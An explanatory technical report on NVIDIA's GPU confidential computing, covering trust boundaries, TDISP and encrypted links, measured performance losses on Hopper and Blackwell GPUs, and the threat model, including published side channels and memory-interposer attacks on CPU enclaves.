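An AI company that rents entire servers may not need a CVM to separate it from other customers. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported that NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal for such companies on October 21. This option lets frontier model developers run their models directly on dedicated servers owned by a cloud provider or another business.

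The customer controls the host's operating system and everything above it. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the infrastructure owner is outside the trust boundary, but the customer's host software and administrators are inside it. This makes the trusted computing base larger than a CVM's. The provider still physically holds the server, so the customer needs attestation to detect tampering and encryption on any links the provider could tap.

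### How TDISP lets a GPU into the CVM

Even with NVLink encrypted, a Blackwell GPU exchanges data with the CPU through bounce buffers. TDISP would make these buffers unnecessary by letting a device that the CVM has checked access the CVM's protected memory directly. TDISP works with Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), a PCIe feature that encrypts and authenticates traffic in hardware at each end of the link.

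In outline, a CVM admits a device as follows:

1. Trusted firmware on the CPU opens an SPDM session with the device, which proves its identity and reports its firmware. The two agree on keys for IDE.

2. The device locks its configuration. The host can no longer redirect the device's address ranges or change its security settings without breaking the arrangement.

3. The CVM checks the device's attestation evidence and a report of the locked configuration. It can refuse the device at this point.

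4. If the CVM accepts, the CPU lets the device read and write the CVM's private memory by DMA. IDE protects the data on the wire.

5. If the host later tampers with the locked configuration, the device leaves the trusted state and stops working with the CVM's private data.

#### Which bounce buffers would disappear

The driver encrypts data in software on the CPU side of a bounce buffer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* confirmed this by monitoring OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while a GPU sent 8.25 GiB to a CVM. The CVM made 17,505 decryption calls totaling 8.44 GiB, or about 517 KB per call, which matched the size of the bounce buffer.

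With TDISP, the PCIe circuits would take over this work, and the driver would no longer have to copy data into shared memory first. CUDA programs could also regain fast access to pinned memory, which is CPU memory that the operating system keeps in place so that a device can use it directly.

Admitting the GPU would remove only the GPU's bounce buffers. The Linux kernel has a separate set for the CVM's virtual disks and network devices, and the same monitoring showed that GPU traffic does not use it. This second set would remain until the disks and network cards also supported TDISP.

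#### What has to support it

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the CPU and GPU both need TDISP and IDE, along with compatible firmware and drivers. Any PCIe switch between them must pass IDE traffic through without decrypting it. Intel's CPU support is called TDX Connect and AMD's is called SEV-TIO, but neither is enough if the GPU driver still uses bounce buffers.

NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025 list only bounce-buffer modes for connecting a CVM to its GPUs. In June 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reported that the hardware and driver support needed for TDISP was not yet shipping on its test system, which had two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s. So no NVIDIA configuration with documented multi-GPU support is known to ship with TDISP in use. Vera Rubin may not need TDISP between CPU and GPU, because they communicate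 over NVLink-C2C, NVIDIA's own chip-to-chip connection, but network cards would still use PCIe.

IDE has also had security flaws. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of such flaws, reported that they might let an attacker with physical or low-level access to the link make a receiver accept stale or corrupted data. To fix them, manufacturers have to follow a change to the PCIe standard and issue firmware updates. A CVM that admits devices through TDISP should therefore check that their firmware includes the fix.

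### Connecting protected servers

NVLink connects GPUs within a server or rack, and a job that needs more GPUs has to use a network. Normally, a network card can read data directly from a GPU's memory and send it to a network card in another server, which writes it into the memory of a GPU there. NVIDIA calls this GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access). The transfer doesn't go through either server's CPU.

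On the B200 system that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* tested, CC mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA completely. The GPU's firewall cannot make an exception for an ordinary network card, since the host controls the card and could use it to copy the model. Data has to take a longer route:

1. The first GPU encrypts the data and writes it to a bounce buffer.
2. The first CVM decrypts it, encrypts it again for the network and puts it in shared memory for the network card.
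3. The second CVM receives and decrypts it, then encrypts it for the second GPU and puts it in another bounce buffer.
4. The second GPU fetches and decrypts it.

Inside the servers, the data goes through three rounds of encryption instead of none, and both CPUs have to process all of it. Pinned memory, which normally speeds up such transfers, is not available.

This is a problem for services that divide inference between servers. One group of GPUs processes the prompts, a stage called prefill, and must then send each prompt's key-value cache to another group, which generates the answers. At the roughly 10 GB/s measured for encrypted transfers on the B200 system, a 5 GB cache would take half a second just to leave one GPU. An operator can avoid this by running both stages on the same server, but then has less freedom to choose hardware that suits each stage.

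Training across servers is harder to rearrange because the GPUs must repeatedly combine their gradients. OpenAI used more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs to train and serve its GPT-6 Astra model, according to 24/7 Wall St. A cluster of that size would have about 12,500 eight-GPU servers, or almost 1,400 racks of 72 GPUs. Even if each rack were protected as a unit, a lot of traffic would still cross the network between racks. The B200 study measured only one server, so it is unknown how much sending that traffic through the CPUs would slow training.

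There is little sign of a fix so far. In August 2025, NVIDIA listed GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with CC mode, rather than as a feature it might enable later. NVIDIA's July 2026 description of multi-GPU protection still covered at most eight GPUs, and its support list for containers does not mention GPUDirect RDMA.

TDISP could remove the obstacle if both the GPU and the network card supported it. The card could then read GPU memory inside the trust boundary without going through the CPU. But the card's hardware and firmware would join the trusted computing base, and the card would have to encrypt data before sending it over the network, because IDE protects only the PCIe link. Each server would also need to verify the other's CPU, GPUs and network card before sending anything, and repeat the check whenever a machine joined the job or replaced a failed one.

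## What the protection costs in speed

Published measurements of the slowdown from CC mode range from less than 1% to more than 40-fold, depending mostly on what the program does. A protected GPU computes at almost full speed, but sending it a command takes several times longer than usual, and copying data to it takes roughly 5 to 15 times longer. A program that loads its data once and then computes for a long time therefore loses little speed, while one that repeatedly exchanges commands or data with the CPU can lose most of it.

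### Computing, commands and copying

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that a B300 with confidential computing on multiplied two large matrices at 99.8% of its unprotected speed. A chain of 96,000 multiplications submitted as one job took 7,038 milliseconds instead of 7,029. A memory test slowed by 9%, which is harder to explain because NVIDIA doesn't encrypt HBM. Each figure comes from a single run.

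Submitting commands to the GPU takes longer in CC mode. A language model runs as a long series of small GPU programs, and the CPU has to submit each one through the encrypted command channel. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid) reports that a submission to a B200 took 15.7 microseconds in CC mode and 3.45 without it. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports 26 microseconds in CC mode and 7.4 without it on a B300.

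Copying suffers most because the CPU encrypts the data in software before it enters the bounce buffer. NVIDIA put the H100's encrypted rate at roughly 4 GB/s, according to the blog post *GPU Confidential Computing*. Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *PipeLLM*, measured a slightly higher rate, and later GPUs have mostly done better:

| GPU | Unprotected | CC mode | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
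| H100 | 55.3 GB/s | 5.8 GB/s | Tan and colleagues |
| H200 | 55.3 GB/s | 10.0 GB/s | Yin and Wang |
| B200 | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5 or about 10 GB/s | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | 55.7 GB/s | 4 to 11 GB/s | Verma and Drean |

Asad and Grunseid give two transfer rates for the B200 and don't explain the difference. They measured about 10 GB/s in tests that varied the transfer size, but used 3.5 GB/s in their comparison with an unprotected GPU. The type of CPU memory may partly explain the gap. Verma and Drean measured 4 to 11 GB/s from pinned memory, which is normally faster, and 15 GB/s from ordinary memory.

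Adding CPU threads doesn't help, because each GPU's secure session uses about one core at a time. With sixteen threads, the B200's rate fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s. Opening more CUDA contexts (separate working sessions with the GPU) can raise the total rate. On an RTX Pro 6000, Yin and Wang increased it from about 5 GB/s with one context to 35 GB/s with 24 contexts.

Consider a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 140 GB of weights. At best, copying them to GPUs one after another would take:

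| Transfer rate | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|
| 4 GB/s | 35 seconds |
| 10 GB/s | 14 seconds |
| 51.6 GB/s, unprotected | 2.7 seconds |

A service that loads its model once a week can ignore the difference. One that swaps models every minute cannot.

### Inference on Hopper GPUs

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, ran three language models on an H100 and an H200 using vLLM, a program for serving models. With the protection on and one request at a time, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated 6.9% fewer tokens per second on the H100 and 8.8% fewer on the H200. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the drops were 4.6% and 6.2%. The first token from these two models arrived 18 to 26% later, a delay of only 5 to 11 milliseconds.

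Judging by the raw speeds, protection adds a roughly fixed delay to each token. On the H100, it added 0.56 milliseconds per token for the smaller model and 0.69 for the larger one. The larger model lost a smaller percentage of its speed mainly because each of its tokens took longer to compute even without protection.

Zhu and colleagues also found almost no loss of speed for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the H100, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the model generated only 2.5 tokens per second. The GPU's memory was fast enough to read the model's compressed weights about 100 times a second. At 400 milliseconds per token, an extra half a millisecond is hard to distinguish from normal variation. A better-tuned 70-billion-parameter model would probably have shown a measurable loss.

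*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) got similar results from an H100 rented on Azure. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model lost 4.4 to 7.5% of its throughput, with smaller losses for longer prompts and larger batches (groups of requests the GPU processes together).

All of these models stayed in GPU memory. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) instead tested one H100 that switched between three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, loading each when its requests came up. The GPU handled 45 to 70% more requests without protection, so protection reduced throughput by 31 to 41%. Once loaded, a model answered requests at the same rate with or without protection. With a 40-second deadline, the protected system finished about half of its requests in time and the unprotected one about 70%.

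The losses were larger still when a single model didn't fit in the GPU's memory. Tan and colleagues ran OPT-66B, whose weights take up 132 GB, on an H100 with 80 GB of memory. The software kept some of the layers in CPU memory and copied them to the GPU each time the model needed them. Turning protection on cut throughput by 83 to 88%. The smaller OPT-30B fit, and it ran about equally fast with protection on or off when few requests came in. When more came in, the software moved key-value caches to CPU memory to make room, and protection reduced performance by 33 to 53%.

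### Inference on a protected CPU

Keeping the whole model on the CPU avoids the encrypted link to the GPU. On a single Intel processor, *Confidential LLM Inference* found that TDX reduced the throughput of Llama 2 models by 5.5 to 10.7% and SGX reduced it by 4.8 to 6.2%, compared with running directly on the machine. These percentages resemble the H100's, but they are relative to an unprotected CPU, and the GPU was still much faster.

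Spreading a model over two processors raised TDX's overhead to 12–24%, partly because its software ignored instructions about which processor's memory to use. SGX's overhead reached 230%. A 70-billion-parameter model, which needed both processors, took longer than the study's target of 200 milliseconds per token, roughly reading speed.

For short prompts handled one at a time, a protected H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a protected CPU. The CPU's price advantage was gone at 128 simultaneous requests, and at fewer when prompts were longer. Intel supported this study and supplied hardware, but the result makes sense because renting a GPU is expensive when it has too little work to do.

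### The 41-fold slowdown in training

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published slowdown, measured in data-parallel training, where each GPU has a full copy of the model and processes different examples. The GPUs must then combine their gradients, usually by passing pieces around a ring.

With *n* GPUs, each GPU sends *n* − 1 pieces to add up the gradients and another *n* − 1 to distribute the totals. It encrypts every piece it sends and decrypts every piece it receives, which makes 4(*n* − 1) operations per exchange. Training the language model GPT-2 XL involved 142 exchanges per step, so with four GPUs, each one performed 4 × 3 × 142 = 1,704 encryptions and decryptions per step.

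Lee and colleagues found that training steps on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long with protection, on average across the models tested, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. They emulated the protection between GPUs because NVIDIA hadn't released a driver that supported it. To do this, they wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs' ordinary compute units. They checked these programs against a real protected H100 and came within 16%, but the check used a single GPU, so it didn't test the traffic between GPUs.

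No NVIDIA product works like this emulation. Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves NVLink unencrypted, and Blackwell encrypts it with dedicated circuits. GPT-2 XL was also an extreme case because each GPU processed only one example per step, so there was little computation to offset the time spent on exchanges. *GPU Confidential Computing* nevertheless attributes both the 41-fold slowdown and the 7% loss in inference speed to the same hardware.

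The study's software advice, to exchange gradients in larger bundles, is more useful than its headline result. When Lee and colleagues increased the bundle size from 44 MB to about 430 MB, the number of exchanges fell from 145 to 9, and training GPT-2 XL was only about three times slower than without protection.

Slowdowns measured on real hardware are far lower. Verma and Drean found that training all the weights of a 31-billion-parameter model on eight H200s lost 18% of its throughput. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, lost 32%. It does less computing per step but needs much of the same coordination. On eight B300s, a 70-billion-parameter model lost 21% with full training and 30% with LoRA.

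### Eight B200s with and without protection

Asad and Grunseid carried out the most detailed study of Blackwell. They ran each workload twice on the same server, with the same GPUs and disks, and changed only whether the GPUs were in CC mode and the virtual machine was under TDX. They also restarted the machine between runs, because earlier jobs could leave a protected GPU running slowly. One early test without a restart showed a 16% loss for a workload whose actual loss was 2%.

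#### Counting submissions

One test ran a 9-billion-parameter model on a single B200 with vLLM, generating tokens for eight requests at once. Each step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it, a difference of 2.28 milliseconds. vLLM makes about 185 submissions per step, and each costs about 12 microseconds extra:

185 × 12 microseconds = 2.22 milliseconds.

The extra submission time therefore accounts for nearly the whole difference. Each step took 51% longer, and the service generated 33% fewer tokens per second (1,179 instead of 1,772). Studies report slowdowns both ways, and the percentage increase in time is always larger than the percentage drop in throughput.

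A larger batch makes each step longer without adding many submissions, so Asad and Grunseid expect the increase in step time to shrink toward 15% on a busy service. But 12 microseconds is a minimum. In another of their tests, 181 separate launches added 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds each. With eight GPUs in the protected group, a launch took about 31 microseconds.

A CUDA graph avoids most of these submissions by letting the software record a sequence of GPU programs once and replay it with a single command. In the 181-launch test, protection made each step 2.4 times as long without a graph, but only 4% longer when one graph covered the whole step. vLLM splits its graphs around each attention layer, so it still made 185 submissions.

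#### Waiting for the last token

The 34 to 39% loss occurred when SGLang, another program for serving models, ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Normally, SGLang prepares the next step while the latest token is still being copied to the CPU. In CC mode, the CPU has to wait for the copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle between steps. With 64 requests at once, GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57%.

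A patch moves this copy to a separate CPU thread, which can wait without holding up the next step. With the patch and full CUDA graphs, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% of its speed in one series of tests. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, it lost a median of 1.2% and at most 6.5%. Part of the improvement comes from the model's size, because fixed delays slow a larger model proportionally less. But Asad and Grunseid also report that the patch cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed.

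#### Several GPUs

For inference on several GPUs, they used MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, with 32 requests at a time. Each request had 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. The speeds are medians of five runs:

| Setup | Unprotected | CC mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs, first session | 2,586 tokens/s | 2,493 tokens/s | 3.6% |
| 8 GPUs, second session | 2,582 tokens/s | 2,510 tokens/s | 2.8% |
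| 4 GPUs | 2,458 tokens/s | 2,420 tokens/s | 1.5% |

The study bases its headline figure of about 1 to 3% for well-configured inference on these results, which benefited from long answers of 2,048 tokens. With 256 tokens of output, the loss on eight GPUs was 14.4%, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt and much less for each new token. With 64 or more simultaneous requests and long answers, it was 5.4%. A service that reads long documents and returns very short answers should therefore expect to lose more than 3%.

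The loss in speed also seems to depend on how the GPUs divide the model. When MiniMax-M2.7 used tensor parallelism for its attention layers, the loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts went from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In a different model that did not use tensor parallelism, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%.

#### The cost of NVLink traffic

Asad and Grunseid attribute the remaining loss to encrypted NVLink traffic. Their table gives a 10% loss of bandwidth for both kinds of group communication they tested, but the speeds beside it don't match:

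| Operation | Unprotected | CC mode | Stated loss | Recalculated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 10% | 15.7% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 10% | 12.8% |

Small writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Encryption may not be the main reason for such delays. Verma and Drean found that CC mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to small exchanges on B300s and 9 to 13 on H200s, even though H200s don't encrypt NVLink. They suspect that the GPU's firmware takes longer to set up each exchange. If they are right, NVIDIA might be able to reduce the delay without changing the hardware.

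#### Training

For training on eight B200s, the headline figure is a 10 to 13% loss:

| Model and number format | Unprotected step | CC mode | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit (bf16) | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit (FP8) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

The headline omits the 8-bit result. This is fairly harmless here because the 8-bit setup was slower than the 16-bit one even without protection, but a company that relies on 8-bit training should run its own test.

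### Why other Blackwell results differ

Three other studies from 2026 tested protected B300s, and the software they used explains much of the spread:

| Study | Software | Effect of CC mode |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Patched SGLang | 1.0 to 7.5% lower throughput |
| Yin and Wang | Mostly unpatched vLLM | 1.1 to 27.6% lower throughput |
| Verma and Drean | TensorRT-LLM, adapted to CC mode | As little as 1% more time between tokens |
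| Verma and Drean | Unpatched vLLM | About 30% to 118% more time between tokens |

NVIDIA advertises performance of "up to 98%" of an unprotected system. Only two of its fourteen test settings reached that level, and the average loss was just under 4%. The unprotected baseline ran with one of SGLang's options for faster communication between GPUs switched off, so the loss may be larger compared with the fastest possible setup.

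Yin and Wang measured the 1.1% loss on a service that received only about one request per second. The GPU had spare capacity, so the delays hardly affected its output. Models that generated tokens at full load lost 13 to 28%.

The studies give different reasons for vLLM's slowdown. Yin and Wang profiled a 27-billion-parameter model with 128 simultaneous requests and found that the time per token rose from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds. They traced nearly all of the increase to six small copies from CPU to GPU in each step. Each copy took about 1.36 milliseconds longer, adding 8.1 milliseconds in total. The formula from the B200 study would predict an increase of only 2.2 milliseconds for the 185 submissions in each step. Each explanation fits the system it came from, so an operator should profile its own software before choosing a fix.

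Commercial interests are another reason for caution. NVIDIA sells the GPUs. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which serves models on protected hardware, and Yin and Wang work at Phala, which runs a confidential-computing cloud. Asad and Grunseid are affiliated with Confidential.ai, whose name suggests a similar business. Phala employees also wrote most of the 2024 Hopper benchmark, which was supported by a grant from the GPU provider io.net. The training study with the 41-fold slowdown and *PipeLLM* came from universities.

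Tinfoil sells confidential computing, yet it published some of the worst results for Blackwell. But it also benefits from showing that it knows how to fix the slowdown. Many of the Blackwell figures also come from only one run per setting.

### Software that recovers the lost speed

CUDA graphs and the separate copying thread are the most useful remedies for inference. CC mode also makes some of CUDA's timers unreliable, which can lead software to choose slow versions of its GPU programs. Patches for SGLang and a related library switch to a different clock on the GPU.

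vLLM users can try a simpler change. By default, vLLM prepares the next step while it copies the last result, which gains nothing in CC mode because the copies have to wait for one another. On a B300 with 128 requests, switching this feature off raised protected throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. Yin and Wang describe the remaining loss as about 1%, but they compare it with an unprotected GPU that also has the feature off. Compared with the normal unprotected setup, which reached 4,522 tokens per second, the loss was still 9%.

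They also wrote a patch of about 30 lines that moves the waiting to another thread. With 512 requests, the patch raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 on an unprotected GPU. They credit the patch with recovering up to 92% of the gap, but by these figures it recovered about half of the gap and reached 92% of the unprotected GPU's speed.

Model loading has more room for improvement. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to put a model of about 63 GB on a protected B300. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by copying through eight CUDA contexts opened in advance. Both times are for protected GPUs, so the 34-fold difference does not show how much protection slows loading. At the measured transfer rate, copying 63 GB should take less than 6 seconds, so inefficient software accounted for most of the original 287 seconds.

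Operators can also avoid some of the slowdown when they set up a service. Verma and Drean recommend using large batches and splitting a model across no more GPUs than it needs. They also advise testing speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together. This normally saves time, but the extra communication between CPU and GPU raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

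#### Encrypting before the GPU asks

None of these changes helps much when a model is too big for the GPU and its weights have to keep crossing the link. For that case, Tan and colleagues built PipeLLM, which encrypts data before the GPU needs it:

1. PipeLLM watches which layers or caches the software copies to the GPU and predicts the next one. This is easy for layers, because a model always uses them in the same order.

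2. While the GPU is still computing, spare CPU threads encrypt the predicted data. Each encrypted message needs the right counter number, so PipeLLM also has to predict how many messages will come first.

3. It blocks changes to the original data. If the program tries to modify it, the processor raises a fault and PipeLLM knows that the encrypted copy is out of date.

4. When the program requests the data, PipeLLM sends the copy it has ready. If the counter hasn't reached the predicted number, PipeLLM sends one-byte dummy messages until it does. If the counter has already passed that number, it has to encrypt the data again.

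With PipeLLM, the loss for models too big for the H100 fell from as much as 88% to less than 20%. For OPT-30B, which had to swap its key-value caches, the loss fell from 33–53% to 5–14%. Even when every prediction about the order was wrong, performance dropped by only about 8%, because the dummy messages let PipeLLM use much of the data it had already encrypted.

The dummy messages also let the host detect when the model is swapping memory and how often PipeLLM's predictions are wrong, though the host can't read the data. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this side channel and leave open how much an attacker could learn from it.

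## Which attacks the protection stops and which it does not

A host that watches PipeLLM's dummy messages can learn something about a model without breaking any encryption. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what NVIDIA promised to prevent. Researchers have found only minor gaps in the GPU's own protection. The more serious attacks of 2025 and 2026 targeted the CPU, which has to attest to the software that controls the GPU.

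### NVIDIA's threat model

A threat model sets out which attacks a product should stop. For CC mode on Hopper and Blackwell, Nertney and Mandakolathur list five kinds of attack as in scope:

- software attacks
- basic physical attacks
- software rollback, which means returning to an old version with known flaws
- attacks on the cryptography
- rollback or replay of data

They exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Nertney gave the same lists for the H100 in 2023. Neither version mentions timing or traffic patterns, so NVIDIA did not explicitly promise to stop PipeLLM's leak.

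NVIDIA does not define "basic" or "sophisticated", but its example of a basic attack uses an interposer, a device that sits between two components and records or alters the traffic between them. NVIDIA's stated goal is to prevent interposers on PCIe and on DDR memory, the standard type of server DRAM, from leaking data or code. Gu and colleagues give opening the GPU's package to probe the HBM or the wiring inside as an example of a sophisticated attack.

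On Hopper GPUs, the "basic physical attacks" that the protection stops may not include a tap on NVLink. In 2023 Nertney wrote that the H100's encryption would defeat attackers who tap "PCIe or NVLink connections". The 2025 version of the passage mentions only PCIe. By then NVIDIA had released Protected PCIe, which leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext.

Insiders aren't a separate group on either list because their attacks can be software attacks, such as an administrator misusing a login, or physical ones, such as a technician using a probe. NVIDIA's marketing blurs this distinction. *Confidential AI Solutions* promises to protect workloads "even from the host infrastructure provider". That is fair for attacks through the provider's software, but the provider also has physical access to the hardware.

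### What each attacker can still do

| Attacker | What the protection prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hypervisor | Reading the CVM's memory, the GPU's protected memory or the encrypted data between them | Stopping the service; observing message sizes and timing; exploiting flaws in the CPU's TEE |
| Another customer | Reaching the victim's GPU, or data left on it | Breaking into the victim's CVM through a bug in its software |
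| Administrator | Reading data through management or debugging tools | Everything the hypervisor can do; removing or reassigning GPUs |
| Person with physical access | Reading data from a tap on PCIe | Attacking the CPU's memory; tapping NVLink on Hopper; trying to open the GPU's package |
| Chip vendor | Very little | Signing malicious firmware or certifying a false identity |

A hypervisor gains little by interrupting the service, because it still cannot read the keys. It would gain far more by exploiting a flaw in the CPU's TEE, because the CVM has full control over its GPU. Gu and colleagues cite twelve publications on security flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX. Many such flaws can be fixed with just a firmware or microcode update, but the operator has to install it, so a customer should check the CPU's reported version as carefully as the GPU's.

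Other customers are in a weaker position to attack. Researchers have attacked NVIDIA GPUs through shared caches, injected code and flaws in Multi-Instance GPU, a feature that splits one GPU among several users. These attacks usually assume that the attacker and victim share a GPU. The released CC modes assign each GPU to a single CVM, so an attacker would have to break into that CVM first.

NVIDIA also blocks customers from making permanent administrative changes to a GPU, which could otherwise harm the next person to rent it.

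The chip vendor is harder to exclude. A customer of a protected Hopper or Blackwell server has to trust both NVIDIA, for the GPU, and Intel or AMD, for the CPU.

### What Gu and colleagues found exposed

To piece together a mostly closed design, Gu and colleagues assigned one GPU to a CVM on a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s.

The researchers added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver. To observe CUDA, which is closed source, they substituted a modified copy of the OpenSSL encryption library that recorded every call. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a real attacker would, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. To interpret the driver's commands to the GPU, they extracted the codes for 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit.

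This work identified six routes between the CVM and the GPU:

| Route | What the host can observe or change |
|---|---|
| Management commands | When commands pass; queue markers, which it may be able to alter so that the GPU skips, repeats or reorders commands |
| Small memory transfers | How long a transfer takes, which hints at its size |
| Reports of memory faults | When a fault occurs |
| Automatic movement of data between CPU and GPU memory | The positions and completion signals of one set-up queue |
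| Commands to erase memory | The commands themselves, which are signed but readable; completion signals, which it can alter |
| CUDA programs and data | Unknown |

From the timing leak on the second route, a host could tell a large transfer from a small one but would struggle to work out an exact size. Gu and colleagues recorded all 4,394 of these transfers over the life of a CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because most of that time was fixed overhead for each request, while 4,096-byte transfers took much longer.

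None of this revealed a prompt or a weight. The researchers rate the fault reports as low risk because faults are rare, and they think signature checks would probably stop a host that tried to redirect the set-up queue to its own commands. The gaps are still worth closing, because Hunt and colleagues' attack on AMD GPUs showed that timing alone can reveal what kind of picture a network is processing. Gu and colleagues did not test whether an H100's timings reveal anything similar.

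The last row of the table shows a bigger limitation. CUDA's route carries the most valuable traffic: the prompts, the weights and the customer's programs. CUDA's driver is closed source, so customers have to trust NVIDIA's claim that this traffic is protected.

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, and their paper records no reply. They recommend encrypting the queue information as well as the commands, and making small transfers take the same time regardless of size. They also found signs that NVIDIA was already improving the design. An early driver used one key both for erasing memory and for other kernel tasks, while later versions have two keys reserved for erasing. One is still unused, and they suspect NVIDIA will eventually use it to encrypt the erase commands.

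### Should the GPU encrypt its own memory?

NVIDIA left the H100's HBM unencrypted, as Graviton had proposed, because encrypting it would slow the GPU and common physical tools cannot reach memory inside its package. An attacker who tried to probe the memory would probably destroy the chip.

One objection is that all the data worth stealing is unencrypted and in one place. A high risk of destroying the chip also deters a provider with thousands of GPUs less than a thief with one. The provider could ruin dozens of GPUs while learning how to modify them, then put a working modified GPU into service before the customer loaded any weights. Attestation might not detect the modification, because it measures firmware and settings, which a passive probe need not change.

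People have also overestimated the cost of physical attacks before. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, note that earlier work estimated that an interposer setup for server memory would cost around $170,000. They built one with secondhand equipment for less than $1,000.

That price drop is limited evidence about the cost of attacking HBM. An interposer can fit between a DRAM module and its slot, while reaching HBM means taking apart a delicate package and keeping it working afterward. TEE.fail did not read any GPU memory. NVIDIA's choice looks sound for a company that wants to keep its data from a cloud provider's staff, but weaker for protecting a model that a government would spend millions to steal.

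#### Does Blackwell encrypt HBM?

*CloakLM* and *Confidential LLM Inference* disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. *CloakLM* says that Blackwell only controls access to it, and NVIDIA's own documents support this. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption for Blackwell's PCIe and NVLink traffic but never for its HBM.

One of their sentences refers to keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but this is not evidence that Blackwell added HBM encryption. Nertney used almost the same sentence about the H100 in 2023, and the H100's HBM is unencrypted.

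A different Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, does encrypt its memory, which may have caused some of the confusion. NVIDIA's release notes state that this GPU encrypts its traffic with "external video memory DRAM". The card has ordinary memory chips outside the GPU's package, where an attacker could reach the connections between them and the GPU.

Blackwell probably encrypts memory outside the package and leaves HBM in plaintext, though NVIDIA has not said so explicitly for the B200. The RTX PRO 6000 weakens the argument from speed, since it shows that NVIDIA can encrypt a GPU's memory traffic when it considers the memory exposed. But HBM is much faster, so encrypting it would still add more overhead.

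### Physical attacks on the CPU's memory

Two research groups disclosed interposer attacks on CPU TEEs in the fall of 2025. These attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). On October 28, the WireTap researchers disclosed TEE.fail, which extended their method to the DDR5 memory used in the latest servers.

TEE.fail requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system. A cloud provider has both, as does anyone who owns a suitable server. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that one version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase and that the attack takes about three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time at about 15 minutes. Either would be short enough for a technician to carry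 out the attack during a routine visit.

On Intel processors, the researchers obtained the key that certifies a machine's attestation reports, even though the machine was fully updated and Intel's checks rated it as trustworthy. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a CVM. AMD had added a feature that hides a CVM's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from a probe on the wires.

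#### Why encryption did not prevent it

The attacks exploit a compromise in how server CPUs encrypt memory. The encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext both times. An observer cannot decrypt a value directly but can see when it repeats. If a program stores only "yes" or "no" at some address, only two ciphertexts will appear there, and an observer who identifies one can recognize it from then on.

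The H100's PCIe encryption avoids this problem by using a new counter value for each message. Intel's early SGX processors for personal computers also varied the encryption with every write, but they protected only a few hundred megabytes. Server CPUs have to protect a terabyte or more, and Intel chose the weaker method to make that practical.

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the encryption engine with a microcode update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now. Operators of existing servers therefore have to manage the risk in other ways.

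#### How a broken CPU undermines a sound GPU

TEE.fail undermines the evidence a customer relies on when deciding to send data to a GPU, without breaking the GPU's firewalls or decrypting its PCIe traffic.

The customer relies on the CPU's report to show that a genuine CVM is running the right driver and the right verifier. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can sign such a report for a machine with no protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how researchers forged a TDX report that passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsensical.

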